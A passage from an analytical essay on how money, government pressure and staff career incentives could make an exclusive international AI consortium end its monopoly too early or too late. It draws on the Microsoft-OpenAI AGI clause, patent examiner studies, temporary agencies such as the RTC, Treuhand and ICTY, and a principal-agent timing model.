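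Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published that October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with it, although OpenAI would spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 either way. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share of revenue at 20%. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, according to GeekWire, so a year's payments came to about $4 billion if the percentage applied to all of it.

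TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how they would decide. Under the published terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. That suited this contract, because OpenAI had a reason to declare too soon. A panel with the same powers would not work against a consortium that profited from delay, because the consortium could avoid review by not making a declaration.

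In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and "okay, fine, we built AGIs" (Windows Central). Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is known to have treated this as a declaration of AGI under their contract. In February 2026, when Amazon became a major investor in OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI 2026).

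Two months later the companies dropped the clause, having tried a definition, a profit threshold and a panel, and set fixed dates instead. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

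Microsoft's sources of income help explain why it agreed to end its exclusivity. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That figure includes shared revenue, but OpenAI also bought large amounts of computing from Microsoft and in 2025 committed to buy another $250 billion worth. Microsoft would therefore keep much of its income from OpenAI after exclusivity ended, and its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI might even gain value if OpenAI could sell through other clouds. A consortium whose members could expect similar income after opening would have less reason to resist it.

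In September 2026, four months after the clause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He also said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches. Brockman could now give an opinion on AGI without moving billions of dollars between the companies or inviting a lawsuit. The timing does little to show that the end of the clause prompted his statement, because Astra was a stronger model than its predecessors and a product launch is a good time for bold claims.

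OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force, so there is no decision to examine for bias. The case still shows that a right to declare can shape negotiations without anyone using it, and that each side will suspect the other's judgement when money depends on it. Parties may respond as Microsoft and OpenAI did, by first arguing over who should judge and by what standard, and then no longer making the money depend on the judgement.

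Governments could not copy that solution so easily. A date works well enough for dividing money, as OpenAI and Microsoft were doing, but an exclusive consortium would exist because of a danger, and Finke observes that a date tracks danger poorly. A declaration of AGI would not establish anything about safety either. Both companies also took part in the talks and could hurt each other, whereas the public and the excluded developers would have no veto over a consortium's decision.

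Forethought's draft resembles the original clause in one respect. Definitive arrangements must replace its interim ones within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. A finding by the project's expert committee that AGI had been developed could therefore start the five-year period. Members that profited from the interim arrangements would have the same reason as Microsoft to call such a finding premature.

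### What fees do to official decisions

The clause shows how companies feared money would affect a judgement. The US Patent and Trademark Office, which funds itself almost entirely through fees, provides better evidence of how money actually does. Applicants pay when they file, but this doesn't cover the cost of examination. The office makes up the difference with a fee when it grants a patent and further fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years later if the owner keeps the patent in force. It collects none of these later fees on applications it rejects.

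In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013), the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman tested whether fee income affected the patent office's decisions. If it did, they reasoned, the office would grant patents more readily where they earned it the most. Owners in some technologies pay to renew their patents much more often than in others, and large companies paid full fees while small ones got a discount. Frakes and Wasserman found that the office did grant patents more readily in technologies with high renewal rates and to large companies.

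The examiners who made these decisions did not receive the fees, so if Frakes and Wasserman are right, an organisation's need for revenue can influence staff who have no personal stake in it, perhaps through managers' instructions or a general sense of how strict to be. The finding supports the idea that entry fees would push a consortium toward opening. But Frakes and Wasserman could detect the pattern only because the office decides hundreds of thousands of applications a year. A consortium would decide only once whether to end exclusivity, so no statistical test could show whether fees had affected its decision.

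The sale of new internet domains is a closer parallel in form, though the evidence is weaker. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, long allowed only a few general endings for web addresses, such as .com and .org. In June 2011 its board voted to let almost anyone apply to run a new one. Each application cost $185,000, and ICANN received 1,930 of them, worth about $357 million before refunds, or several times its normal annual revenue. Successful applicants would then pay at least $25,000 a year for as long as they ran the domain. If several applicants wanted the same name and could not agree, ICANN could auction it. The 2016 auction for .web raised $135 million.

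ICANN's chairman, Peter Dengate Thrush, presided over the vote in the last week of his term. Within weeks he became executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a company that planned to apply for new domains. The calculation at the start of this section predicts this for a leader who expects a one-off gain. Critics saw an obvious conflict of interest.

It is still hard to show that either ICANN or Dengate Thrush acted too early. ICANN had been working on the policy for years, and the board approved it by 13 votes to 1 with two abstentions, so one member's vote made no difference. ICANN said the application fee only covered costs, and about $60,000 of each fee was for risks such as lawsuits. Trademark owners and some governments wanted stronger safeguards first, but they had interests too, since many companies expected to pay for defensive registrations in domains they did not want. A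 mistake would also have been much less serious than a premature end to an AI monopoly, because governments and courts can deal with the harm from fraud and confusion on the web afterwards.

### How member states apply pressure

Even a consortium with no financial interest in when its monopoly ends would answer to governments that might have one. Member states can influence an international organisation through funding and appointments, and by threatening to leave.

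Funding gives member states their most routine influence. A government can pay late, withhold its contribution, or replace general support with grants for projects it likes. Vaubel and colleagues' finding that staff growth slowed after the United States cut contributions suggests that this pressure can limit an organisation's size. It is less reliable for reversing a decision. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, admitted Palestine in 2011, US law required the government to stop paying contributions that made up 22% of the budget. UNESCO cut its spending and kept Palestine as a member.

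Pressure over appointments can be more personal. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and verifies the destruction of weapons. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the treaty while the United States was preparing for a possible war there. The US government accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold funding. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but did not reinstate him. A consortium's director general who was about to sign or refuse an end certificate against the wishes of its largest member would probably know about Bustani's dismissal.

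The best statistical evidence that powerful members influence technical decisions concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions, such as cutting a deficit or reforming a tax. Its staff negotiate the terms and its executive board approves them, with votes weighted towards large shareholders such as the United States. Many people had suspected that countries useful to those shareholders got easier terms, but a simple comparison would not prove this because those countries differ from others in many ways.

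Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland addressed the problem in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) by studying temporary members of the UN Security Council. These members hold ten of the fifteen seats, serve for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately. The major powers want their votes, so a country becomes more valuable to those powers when it joins and less valuable when it leaves. Regional groups often fill the seats by rotation, so the timing usually has little to do with a country's finances. Dreher and colleagues examined up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Countries on the Security Council received about 30% fewer conditions than others.

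The number of conditions is a crude measure, since one severe condition may matter more than five trivial ones, and the Security Council's temporary members are not chosen at random. But other research points the same way. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it sat on the Council, and UN aid by 8%. The IMF has a large professional staff and detailed procedures, yet its decisions still appear to have reflected what its shareholders wanted from a country on the Council. An AI consortium's safety assessment could come under similar pressure. A government that wanted the monopoly to end could offer other members trade concessions or military help in exchange for their votes, and these offers would not appear in the technical file.

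The threat to leave has recently become more believable. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration announced that the country would also leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. In a memorandum of January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international organisations and agreements, 31 of them connected with the UN, including its main climate treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency was not on the list.

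The loss of its largest funder forced the World Health Organization to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and to eliminate many posts. But it continues to operate, and other countries still belong to it. An exclusive AI consortium might not survive a similar withdrawal. In Forethought's design, half of the computing power would be on US territory, and the United States would hold more than half of the equity. If it left and resumed private development, exclusivity would end without any certificate. A certifier who believed a US threat to leave might sign early to keep at least some safety rules in place, and could sincerely believe this was the less dangerous choice. The certificate would then rest on a judgement about American politics, although it would be worded as a finding about safety.

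Smaller members could also make threats. Forethought lists several that countries could use to persuade the United States to join an international project, including refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them, supplying China instead, and closing their markets to American AI. Countries could try the same threats later to force the monopoly open. Forethought argues that such threats might not need to be very credible if the countries making them asked little of the United States. Giving up a monopoly is a lot to ask, so threats meant to end one would have to be more credible.

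A member government could also use the project's own safeguards to bargain over when exclusivity ends. Forethought's proposal would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, and would split the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. With nine founders, four could keep the models locked. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project.

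### Why members would disagree

Member states would disagree about whether to open early, partly because they own different shares of the consortium and buy different amounts of AI. A monopoly charges its customers more than competing firms would and passes the extra profit to its shareholders. A country gains on balance from the monopoly if its share of the profits is larger than its share of the purchases.

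Suppose countries buy AI in proportion to the size of their economies. The United States accounts for about 26% of world output and would own 52% of Forethought's project, so it would receive about twice as much of the extra profit as its own customers paid. The other eight founders produce about 18% of world output and would own 15%, so they would lose slightly. Everyone else produces about 56% and would own at most 33%, some of which would belong to companies. This rough calculation, which leaves out the purchases that high prices discourage, suggests that the country with the most votes would also have the strongest financial reason to delay, and that most of the world would have a reason to open.

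The 10% of the equity set aside for countries that follow the rules might soften their opposition. Half of it would go to countries in equal shares and half according to population. If profits were $100 billion a year, the equal shares would bring each of about 190 countries $26 million a year. That would be a significant sum for a small island state, perhaps worth more to it than cheaper AI. It would hardly matter to Brazil or Indonesia, which might gain more from competition even when the part based on population is included.

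Member states would also have other interests. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make chips or the equipment to produce them, and might sell more if several developers were competing to buy, but they might also sell plenty to a project that planned training runs ten times larger than anyone else's. A country with a promising AI company outside the project would face constant lobbying from it, which a later section covers. A government that feared a reckless foreign developer more than high prices would want the ban to last even if the government lost money every year. The United States could change sides after an election if a new president thought American companies would win an open race.

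The voting rule determines which pressures affect the decision, so opposing pressures would not necessarily cancel out and leave the certifier near the neutral date. If ending exclusivity required two thirds of the votes, members holding just over a third could prolong the monopoly. If a simple majority were enough, the United States already has one, so the other members would have to influence Washington instead of one another.

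## What leaders and staff expect after the monopoly ends

Governments would continue as before after exclusivity ended, but many of the consortium's employees would have to think about their next jobs. They could have a reason to delay the end of the monopoly or to hurry it, depending on the jobs they expect to find. A senior researcher, a director general and an inspector could have very different prospects.

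### Rival bids for researchers

While exclusivity lasts, anyone who wants to do research on the most advanced AI has only one lawful employer. In a labour market with a single buyer, which economists call a monopsony, the employer can usually pay less than competing employers would, because its staff have no better option. An end certificate would let other employers bid for these researchers, and even those who stayed would probably get a raise, since the consortium would have to match outside offers. This is an inference from other labour markets, because nobody has ever had a monopoly on frontier AI research.

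American baseball went through a similar change. Until the mid-1970s, a "reserve clause" let each team keep renewing a player's contract, so he could not sign with another team. In December 1975 an arbitrator ruled that a team could renew a contract for only one year. The average major-league salary then rose from about $52,000 in 1976 to about $144,000 in 1980, far more than inflation explains.

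The sums in AI are much larger. In July 2025 Meta reportedly offered top researchers up to $100 million to join. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, reports three reactions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Mann thought them cheap compared with the value such people create. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. All three worked for companies competing for the same people, so none was neutral.

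Chinese companies are also bidding for AI researchers. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the annual pay of elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports packages above 100 million yuan for a few people in each company's model team. It also describes a lower-paid researcher who went from 1 million to 3 million yuan by changing employers. If a consortium researcher expected the same raise when the monopoly ended, each year of delay would cost them about $280,000. Many of these figures come from recruiters and anonymous employees, and they describe the best-paid part of the profession.

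Consortium researchers might attract even higher bids. According to 智能涌现, employers are paying partly for "recipes", the practical knowledge of model training that people gain through expensive trial and error. One recruiter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most costly stage of building a model. After ten years of exclusivity, almost everyone with an up-to-date recipe would work for the consortium.

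The bids could also be small, because AI systems might by then do most AI research themselves, making human researchers less valuable. If the non-compete clause that Hausenloy and colleagues recommend outlasted exclusivity, researchers could not accept the offers and would have less reason to hurry its end. Under Forethought's design, many researchers might already work for a private company that the project had hired, so their gain would depend on that company's prospects in an open market.

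Job offers worth millions sometimes fail because candidates also care about a company's mission and the people they would work with. IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026) relays an account from the coding company Cursor that its head of recruitment once bought a sought-after candidate an unusual stringed instrument. Someone who joined the consortium out of fear of AI might turn down any company that wanted to build it faster.

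### Leaders and support staff

A consortium's chief scientist could hope to make more by founding a company than from a salary. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) describes a run of senior researchers leaving large companies to found their own. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years and took three leading researchers with him. Lin Junyang, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026 and started a company about two months later. Investors valued it at $2 billion before it had a product, revenue or a public name. The consortium's chief scientist could not lawfully start a frontier AI company until exclusivity ended, and would therefore have a strong financial reason to want an early certificate.

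Directors general with a background in diplomacy or administration would probably not attract that kind of investment. Some might join the industry, as ICANN's chairman did after the vote on new domains. Others would want another public post, which would require the support of governments. In November 2025 Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi for UN secretary-general while he was head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A candidate for that job has to avoid a veto from any of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Grossi's candidacy doesn't show that ambition affected the agency's work, but a consortium's director in the same position would have reason to time the certification to suit the major powers.

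Senior managers below the director would have experience running an organisation that no longer had an equivalent. They could move to other international bodies, but employers would not compete to hire them. Support staff would have the least to gain. If a consortium paid at least 50% more than comparable national employers, as estimated earlier for international organisations, an accountant or a security officer who had to return to the national job market could lose a third of their income. Inspectors whose only task was to enforce the ban might not find similar work unless the consortium went on to inspect other developers.

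A majority of the staff could therefore favour delay while the people who best understood the safety evidence favoured opening. The size of each group would matter less than the work its members do. An accountant who dreads the end of exclusivity can do little to postpone it, but a researcher can affect the timing by deciding which test to run next.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

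Prospects like these matter only if they affect official decisions, and there is evidence from the US patent office that they do. Frakes and Wasserman had already found signs that fee income influenced decisions there. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, looked instead at the examiners' careers. Many examiners leave to join the law firms that file patent applications for inventors. An examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. Examiners know when they are dealing with a possible employer because the firm's name appears on the correspondence.

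Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent applications, with decisions from 2001 to 2016, to the examiners who handled them, and used public lists of patent practitioners to find where former examiners went to work. Their strictest comparison accounted for examiners who are lenient with everyone and firms that do well with every examiner. Examiners still granted patents to their future employers 8.5 percentage points more often than to other firms. Looser comparisons gave differences of up to 11.9 points. These differences are relative increases of 12.6% to 17.6%.

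Tabakovic and Wollmann tested several innocent explanations for such a pattern. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised unit, so examiners had little chance to pick easy applications from firms they liked. But an examiner might have received excellent applications from a firm, approved them on merit and then decided that it would be a good place to work. To check this, the researchers looked up where the examiners had studied, since people often want to work near their old university. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their university, while those who stayed at the office were not.

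The difference also grew when jobs were easier to get, from an average of 7.4 percentage points in years when private employers added few jobs to 16 points in years of strong growth. Examiners were also generous to other firms with offices near their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that weaker inventions got through.

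This can happen without a corrupt bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that an official can learn from past hiring how well leniency is rewarded, without discussing it. In that case, investigators looking for a bribe or a secret agreement would find neither.

*The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) notes that studies of different agencies reach different conclusions. For example, Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research by deHaan and colleagues on the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which found that law firms defending companies against the commission hired its tougher prosecutors. A prosecutor who hopes for such a job has a reason to win cases. Even at the patent office, examiners who later became practitioners granted patents that received 6–9% more citations on average than their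 colleagues'. Perhaps the prospect of a better job made them work harder, except on a future employer's applications.

A safety researcher at a consortium might also impress a future employer by finding a flaw that others had missed, but AI companies waiting to build would rather have the certificate than learn of another flaw. It is less clear that any of them would reward a particular researcher for it. A patent examiner's leniency benefits one law firm, which knows who the examiner was, while an end certificate would benefit every waiting company. The patent study is therefore more relevant to decisions about individual developers, such as approving a company's training run under Forethought's draft, than to the end certificate.

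### Three temporary bodies

Patent examiners change jobs while their office stays open. Bodies that governments meant to be temporary help show how staff behave when the organisation itself is ending. The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) sold the assets of failed American savings and loan associations, which were mostly mortgage lenders. The Treuhandanstalt, or Treuhand, privatised East Germany's state-owned companies. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried people accused of war crimes.

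| Body | Planned end | Actual end | Provision for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTC | End of 1996; Congress later chose the end of 1995 | End of 1995 | About 1,300 permanent employees had a right to other federal jobs; most of the 3,900 temporary ones did not |
| Treuhand | End of 1994 | End of 1994 | Good pay and bonuses, with little long-term security; some staff moved to a successor |
| ICTY | 2010 | End of 2017 | Limited contracts and no special payment for staying; some work moved to a successor |

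The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) closed on time even though most of its staff had no guarantee of another job. Helfer (1995), then chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), explained the arrangements to the Senate in *The Statutory Transition of the Remaining Operations of the Resolution Trust Corporation*. Permanent RTC employees had a right to work at the FDIC, but they made up only a quarter of the workforce. Since early 1992 the two agencies had hired almost everyone else on temporary contracts so that they could shrink later. The RTC is therefore weak evidence that staff will not resist closure if they have somewhere to go.

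Congress had fixed the date by law, and the staff could not change it. Cassell and Hoffmann (2009), in *Managing a $700 Billion Bailout*, add that the RTC could pay bonuses for selling institutions and assets quickly, because it needed employees "to work themselves out of a job". They also show that much of the delay came from Congress rather than the staff. Congress repeatedly gave the RTC too little money to finish, and in the third quarter of 1992 the RTC almost stopped closing failed institutions.

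Critics accused the RTC at different times of dumping assets and of taking too long to sell them (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The RTC met its deadline partly by giving its most difficult work to another agency. When it closed, it passed $7.7 billion of unsold assets to the FDIC, according to Lawson (2020), in *Resolution Trust Corporation*. Helfer had expected many of these to be hard to sell, such as polluted land.

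An older American agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, had no deadline for closing. Congress set it up in 1933 to refinance the mortgages of people about to lose their homes, and told it to close when it had achieved its purposes, which took 18 years. Savings and loan associations pressed it to sell them its good loans, but its managers resisted for some time, arguing that a hasty sale would cost taxpayers money. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would have made the same argument. But Cassell and Hoffmann found that the agency roughly broke even, had been cutting staff for years and encouraged borrowers to repay early. Its mortgages ran for 15 years and later for up to 25, so 18 years is not obviously too long.

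The Treuhand shows what can happen when leaders are determined to finish. Its president, Birgit Breuel, wanted to privatise as quickly as possible. According to The Independent, which called the process "the fire sale of the century", the Treuhand had about 14,000 companies in 1990 and only 60 left to sell at the end of 1994. German History in Documents and Images' *Closing the Treuhandanstalt [Trusteeship Agency]* notes that early sales contracts had no penalties for buyers who broke their promises. In 1992 Breuel estimated that 20–30% of the promised jobs would never appear.

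Staff incentives may have contributed to the haste. Many managers came from West German companies and could hope to return to business afterwards. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bonuszahlungen an leitende Angestellte der Treuhandanstalt* records a question about press reports that 273 directors and department heads had received DM 13.1 million in bonuses, about DM 48,000 each on average. The government replied that the Treuhand's board had introduced performance-related pay for managers. Such pay encourages speed if managers earn it by completing sales. But there would probably have been haste without any bonuses, because Breuel believed in rapid privatisation and the German government was paying the losses of unsold companies.

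On 1 January 1995 the Treuhand took a new name and continued with fewer tasks, including checking whether buyers kept their promises. Some of its employees kept their jobs. A consortium could similarly announce the end of exclusivity on schedule and leave a successor to discover which of the new developers' safety commitments were unenforceable.

The ICTY looks like the clearest case of late bias, since it closed seven years after its target. From 2004, its president and prosecutor also had to send the Security Council their own assessment of its progress every six months (ICTY (2017)). However, several suspects were still free as 2010 approached. Serbian authorities arrested Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general, only in May 2011, after he had spent 16 years on the run (JURIST, *Staff shortages burdening UN war crimes tribunals* (2011)). The tribunal needed him in custody to finish his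 trial, and it gave its judgement in November 2017.

Fugitives do not explain all of the delay. The tribunal's other remaining case was the appeal of Jadranko Prlić and five other Bosnian Croat leaders, who had surrendered in 2004. Their trial judgement came in 2013 and the appeal judgement in 2017. The case was exceptionally large, and a shortage of experienced staff slowed the tribunal's work generally. Some judges and officials may also have been in no hurry, but we cannot tell that from the dates alone. By mid-2017 all 161 people the tribunal had indicted were accounted for, according to the ICTY's *Annual Report 2017* (2017). An AI consortium would have no comparable list for judging whether its work was done.

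### When skilled people leave early

Many of the tribunal's staff left before it closed. In 2004 member states failed to pay their contributions, and the tribunal and its sister court for Rwanda had to stop hiring. According to a United Nations budget report, large numbers of people left, including senior staff, and the empty posts put the completion schedule at risk. The ICTY's president, Patrick Robinson, later told the General Assembly that experienced employees were leaving "at an alarming rate" for more secure jobs (UN News' *UN war crimes tribunals appeal to General Assembly for resources, staffing support*).

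The Rwanda tribunal had the same problem. Its president, Dennis Byron, said in 2010 that many of its best people were leaving for similar institutions that could offer longer contracts, according to *Departure of Experienced Staff, a "Stumbling Block" for Completion Strategy* (2010). The following year the ICTY expected departures to accelerate as it approached its end, and it asked for permission to hire former interns without the usual six-month wait, according to UN News' *Staffing crisis hindering efforts to complete work of UN criminal tribunals* (2011). The UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive proposal on appropriate incentives to retain staff* acknowledged that keeping people in key posts was critical, but that the UN's pay rules did not provide for a retention payment.

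These employees protected their careers by leaving rather than by prolonging the work, although their departures probably prolonged it anyway. The timing of departures would be different at an AI consortium. As long as the ban looked permanent, its researchers could not do similar work elsewhere, so exclusivity would help to keep them. Once the ban seemed likely to end, companies could offer them contracts starting on the day the certificate was issued, and would-be founders might leave sooner to raise money. The consortium could therefore lose its best evaluators when the certifier most needed them.

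The departures would also change the balance of opinion among those who remained. A team of 100 safety evaluators might begin evenly divided between people with good outside prospects, who want exclusivity to end, and people with poor prospects, who want it to continue. If 40% of the first group and 5% of the second left each year, 18 and 45 would remain after two years. Those with a reason to delay the end of exclusivity would then outnumber the others by more than two to one.

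Losing evaluators would do damage even if nobody were biased. In the earlier invented example, a certifier with no stake needed four years of clean tests to bring the probability of a hidden flaw from 20% to below 2%. Suppose departures cut the chance of finding a flaw in any year from one in two to one in four. Another year of testing would then be less useful, so it would make sense to stop testing when the probability of a flaw reached 4% instead of 2%. But each clean result would also be weaker evidence of safety, so reaching 4% would take seven years. The certifier would end the monopoly three years later and accept a greater risk of disaster.

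## How inside knowledge turns a preference into a late or early decision

Even if member states kept the final vote on ending exclusivity, they would depend on the consortium for evidence. Its staff would know more about its systems than any government, and they would choose which tests to run and when.

Some of this inequality would be deliberate. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep MAGIC's computers off the internet and threaten scientists with prison for disclosing classified information. They have a serious reason for secrecy, since a technique that gets the same performance out of a smaller, safer model could make the largest existing models much more powerful if it leaked. The evidence most likely to convince a member state might therefore be too dangerous to share with that state.

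Full access would not solve the problem either, because a government with all the test results might still need the developer's help to interpret them. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, notes that developers often keep control of key information and that pre-release tests do not always predict how a system behaves in use.

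Economists call a better-informed adviser the agent and the party it advises the principal. Here the consortium is the agent and the member states, treated for now as a single decision-maker, are the principal. Two models of timing decisions fit the case well. In one, the agent knows the answer and gives advice that the principal cannot check. In the other, the agent doesn't know the answer but controls the tests that could reveal it.

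### A model of when to act

*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a principal who must decide when to take a single step, on the advice of an agent who would prefer to take it earlier or later than the principal would. In its business examples, a product manager may want to launch early to build an empire, and a plant manager may put off a closure to avoid moving. When the principal acts, the principal receives *θX* − *I* and the agent receives *θX* − *I* + *b*.

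| Symbol | In the model | For an AI consortium |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | A quantity that everyone can observe and that changes over time | What the world would gain from open development if outsiders were fully ready for it |
| *θ* | A number that only the agent knows | How ready outsiders are, and so how much of that gain would survive accidents and safety costs |
| *I* | The cost of acting | The one-off cost of opening, such as setting up inspections and losing central control |
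| *b* | The agent's private gain from acting, or loss if negative | Fees and job offers if positive; lost budgets, lost prestige and fear of blame if negative |
| *β* | A number above 1 that depends on how *X* changes and how heavily both sides discount the future | How much it pays to be patient: the closer *β* is to 1, the longer the best wait |

If the states knew *θ*, they would open when *X* first reached

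(*β*/(*β* − 1)) × *I*/*θ*.

The consortium would rather open when *X* reached

(*β*/(*β* − 1)) × (*I* − *b*)/*θ*.

The first threshold gives the neutral date. The consortium's threshold rises when *b* is negative, which produces late bias, and falls when *b* is positive, which produces early bias.

Suppose that opening costs 100, outsiders are fully ready (*θ* = 1), *X* grows steadily at 20% a year and both sides discount the future at 25% a year. Without random fluctuations, *β* is the discount rate divided by the growth rate, or 1.25, so *β*/(*β* − 1) is 5 and the states would open at *X* = 500. Opening at any *X* above 100 brings a net gain, but waiting is worth more until *X* reaches 500. Putting off the cost of 100 for a year saves 25, while putting off the gain loses only about 5% of it, because 20% growth offsets most of the 25% discount. The saving and the loss are equal when the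 gain is 500.

A consortium that would lose 50 from opening (*b* = −50) acts as if the cost were 150, so it prefers to wait until *X* reaches 750, about 2.0 years after the neutral date. One that would gain 30 (*b* = +30) acts as if the cost were 70 and prefers to open when *X* reaches 350, about 1.8 years before the neutral date. If outsiders were only half as ready, all three thresholds would double and the dates would come about 3.5 years later, but the gaps between the dates would stay the same.

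The gap depends on how fast *X* grows. If *X* grew by only 10% a year, a private loss of 50 would delay the decision by about 4 years instead of 2, at any discount rate above 10%. A consortium's bias would therefore cause the longest delays where the benefits of opening were growing slowly. Grenadier and colleagues get the same results if the two sides differ in impatience rather than in private gains. A director general who discounts everything after their term ends would be an example.

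### Why states would follow late advice and doubt early advice

The states do not know *θ*, so they have to decide whether to believe the consortium. Their best response depends on whether the consortium prefers to end its monopoly late or early.

Suppose the consortium has a late bias, with *b* = −50. It says "wait" until *X* reaches 750 and then says "open". The states can then work out that *θ* is 1 and that they should have opened at 500, two years ago. Further delay would make things worse, so they open at once. The consortium knows that they will follow its advice, so it has no reason to misstate *θ* when its preferred date arrives. Its advice is honest but late. Even if the states suspect all along that the consortium is stalling, they do better to wait for the information than to guess, as long as the bias is moderate.

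Now suppose the consortium has an early bias, with *b* = +30, and recommends opening at 350. If the states took this at face value, they would again infer that *θ* is 1, but this time they could use the information to wait until 500. The consortium would expect this and exaggerate how ready outsiders were, and the states would expect the exaggeration and stop believing precise advice.

A consortium that wants to open early can still convey some information. In a simpler version of the model, adapted from the appendix to the paper, the neutral date is equally likely to fall at any time between 10 and 20 years after the founding, and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. A consortium that wants to open 1.25 years early can credibly report only whether the neutral date falls before or after year 17.5. The states open after 13.75 years if it reports "before" and after 18.75 years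 if it reports "after". They can believe a report of "after" because it goes against what the consortium wants. Grenadier and colleagues find that regular communication does no better than a single message at the start when the bias is early, but makes a large difference when the bias is late.

This difference determines whether the states should hand over the decision. If the consortium has a late bias, the states mostly get its preferred date anyway, and by handing over the decision they would lose the power to open without its advice when they ran out of patience. If it has an early bias, handing over the decision can help. In the 10-to-20-year example, a consortium with full authority always opens 1.25 years too soon. States that keep the decision are right on average, but their typical error is about 1.9 years because they have so little information. They do better by delegating until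 the bias reaches about 2.9 years. Beyond that, they should choose a date without advice.

In the working-paper version of *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015) conclude that a firm should never delegate a plant closure but may sometimes delegate a product launch. An end certificate is like a plant closure for support staff, but more like a product launch for a chief scientist with investors waiting.

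In this model, *b* is the disagreement between the consortium and the states, and the states may have biases of their own. If governments were impatient to open and the consortium was neutral, it would look late-biased to them, and they would follow its advice and wait until the neutral date. But if governments profited from exclusivity, a neutral consortium would look early-biased, and they would not fully believe it when it correctly told them to open. The United States would be in that position if Forethought's design made it as much money as the earlier rough calculation suggested. A certifier with no stake would then not be enough to end the monopoly on time.

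### A latest date and an earliest date

The states might do better if they could commit to a rule in advance. Grenadier and colleagues show that the best rule lets the agent choose freely within a limit, which is a latest date if the agent is biased toward deciding late and an earliest date if it is biased toward deciding early. Economists have known similar results for one-off decisions since the 1970s, and *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states one in a form that is easy to convert into years.

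Take the example in which the neutral date is equally likely to fall anywhere between years 10 and 20, and let the consortium prefer to open *k* years late. If the states set a latest date *L*, it changes the outcome only when the consortium would have waited longer, which means that the neutral date lies between *L* − *k* and 20. The average neutral date in those cases is (*L* − *k* + 20)/2. The states lose least if they open at that average, so

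*L* = (*L* − *k* + 20)/2, which gives *L* = 20 − *k*.

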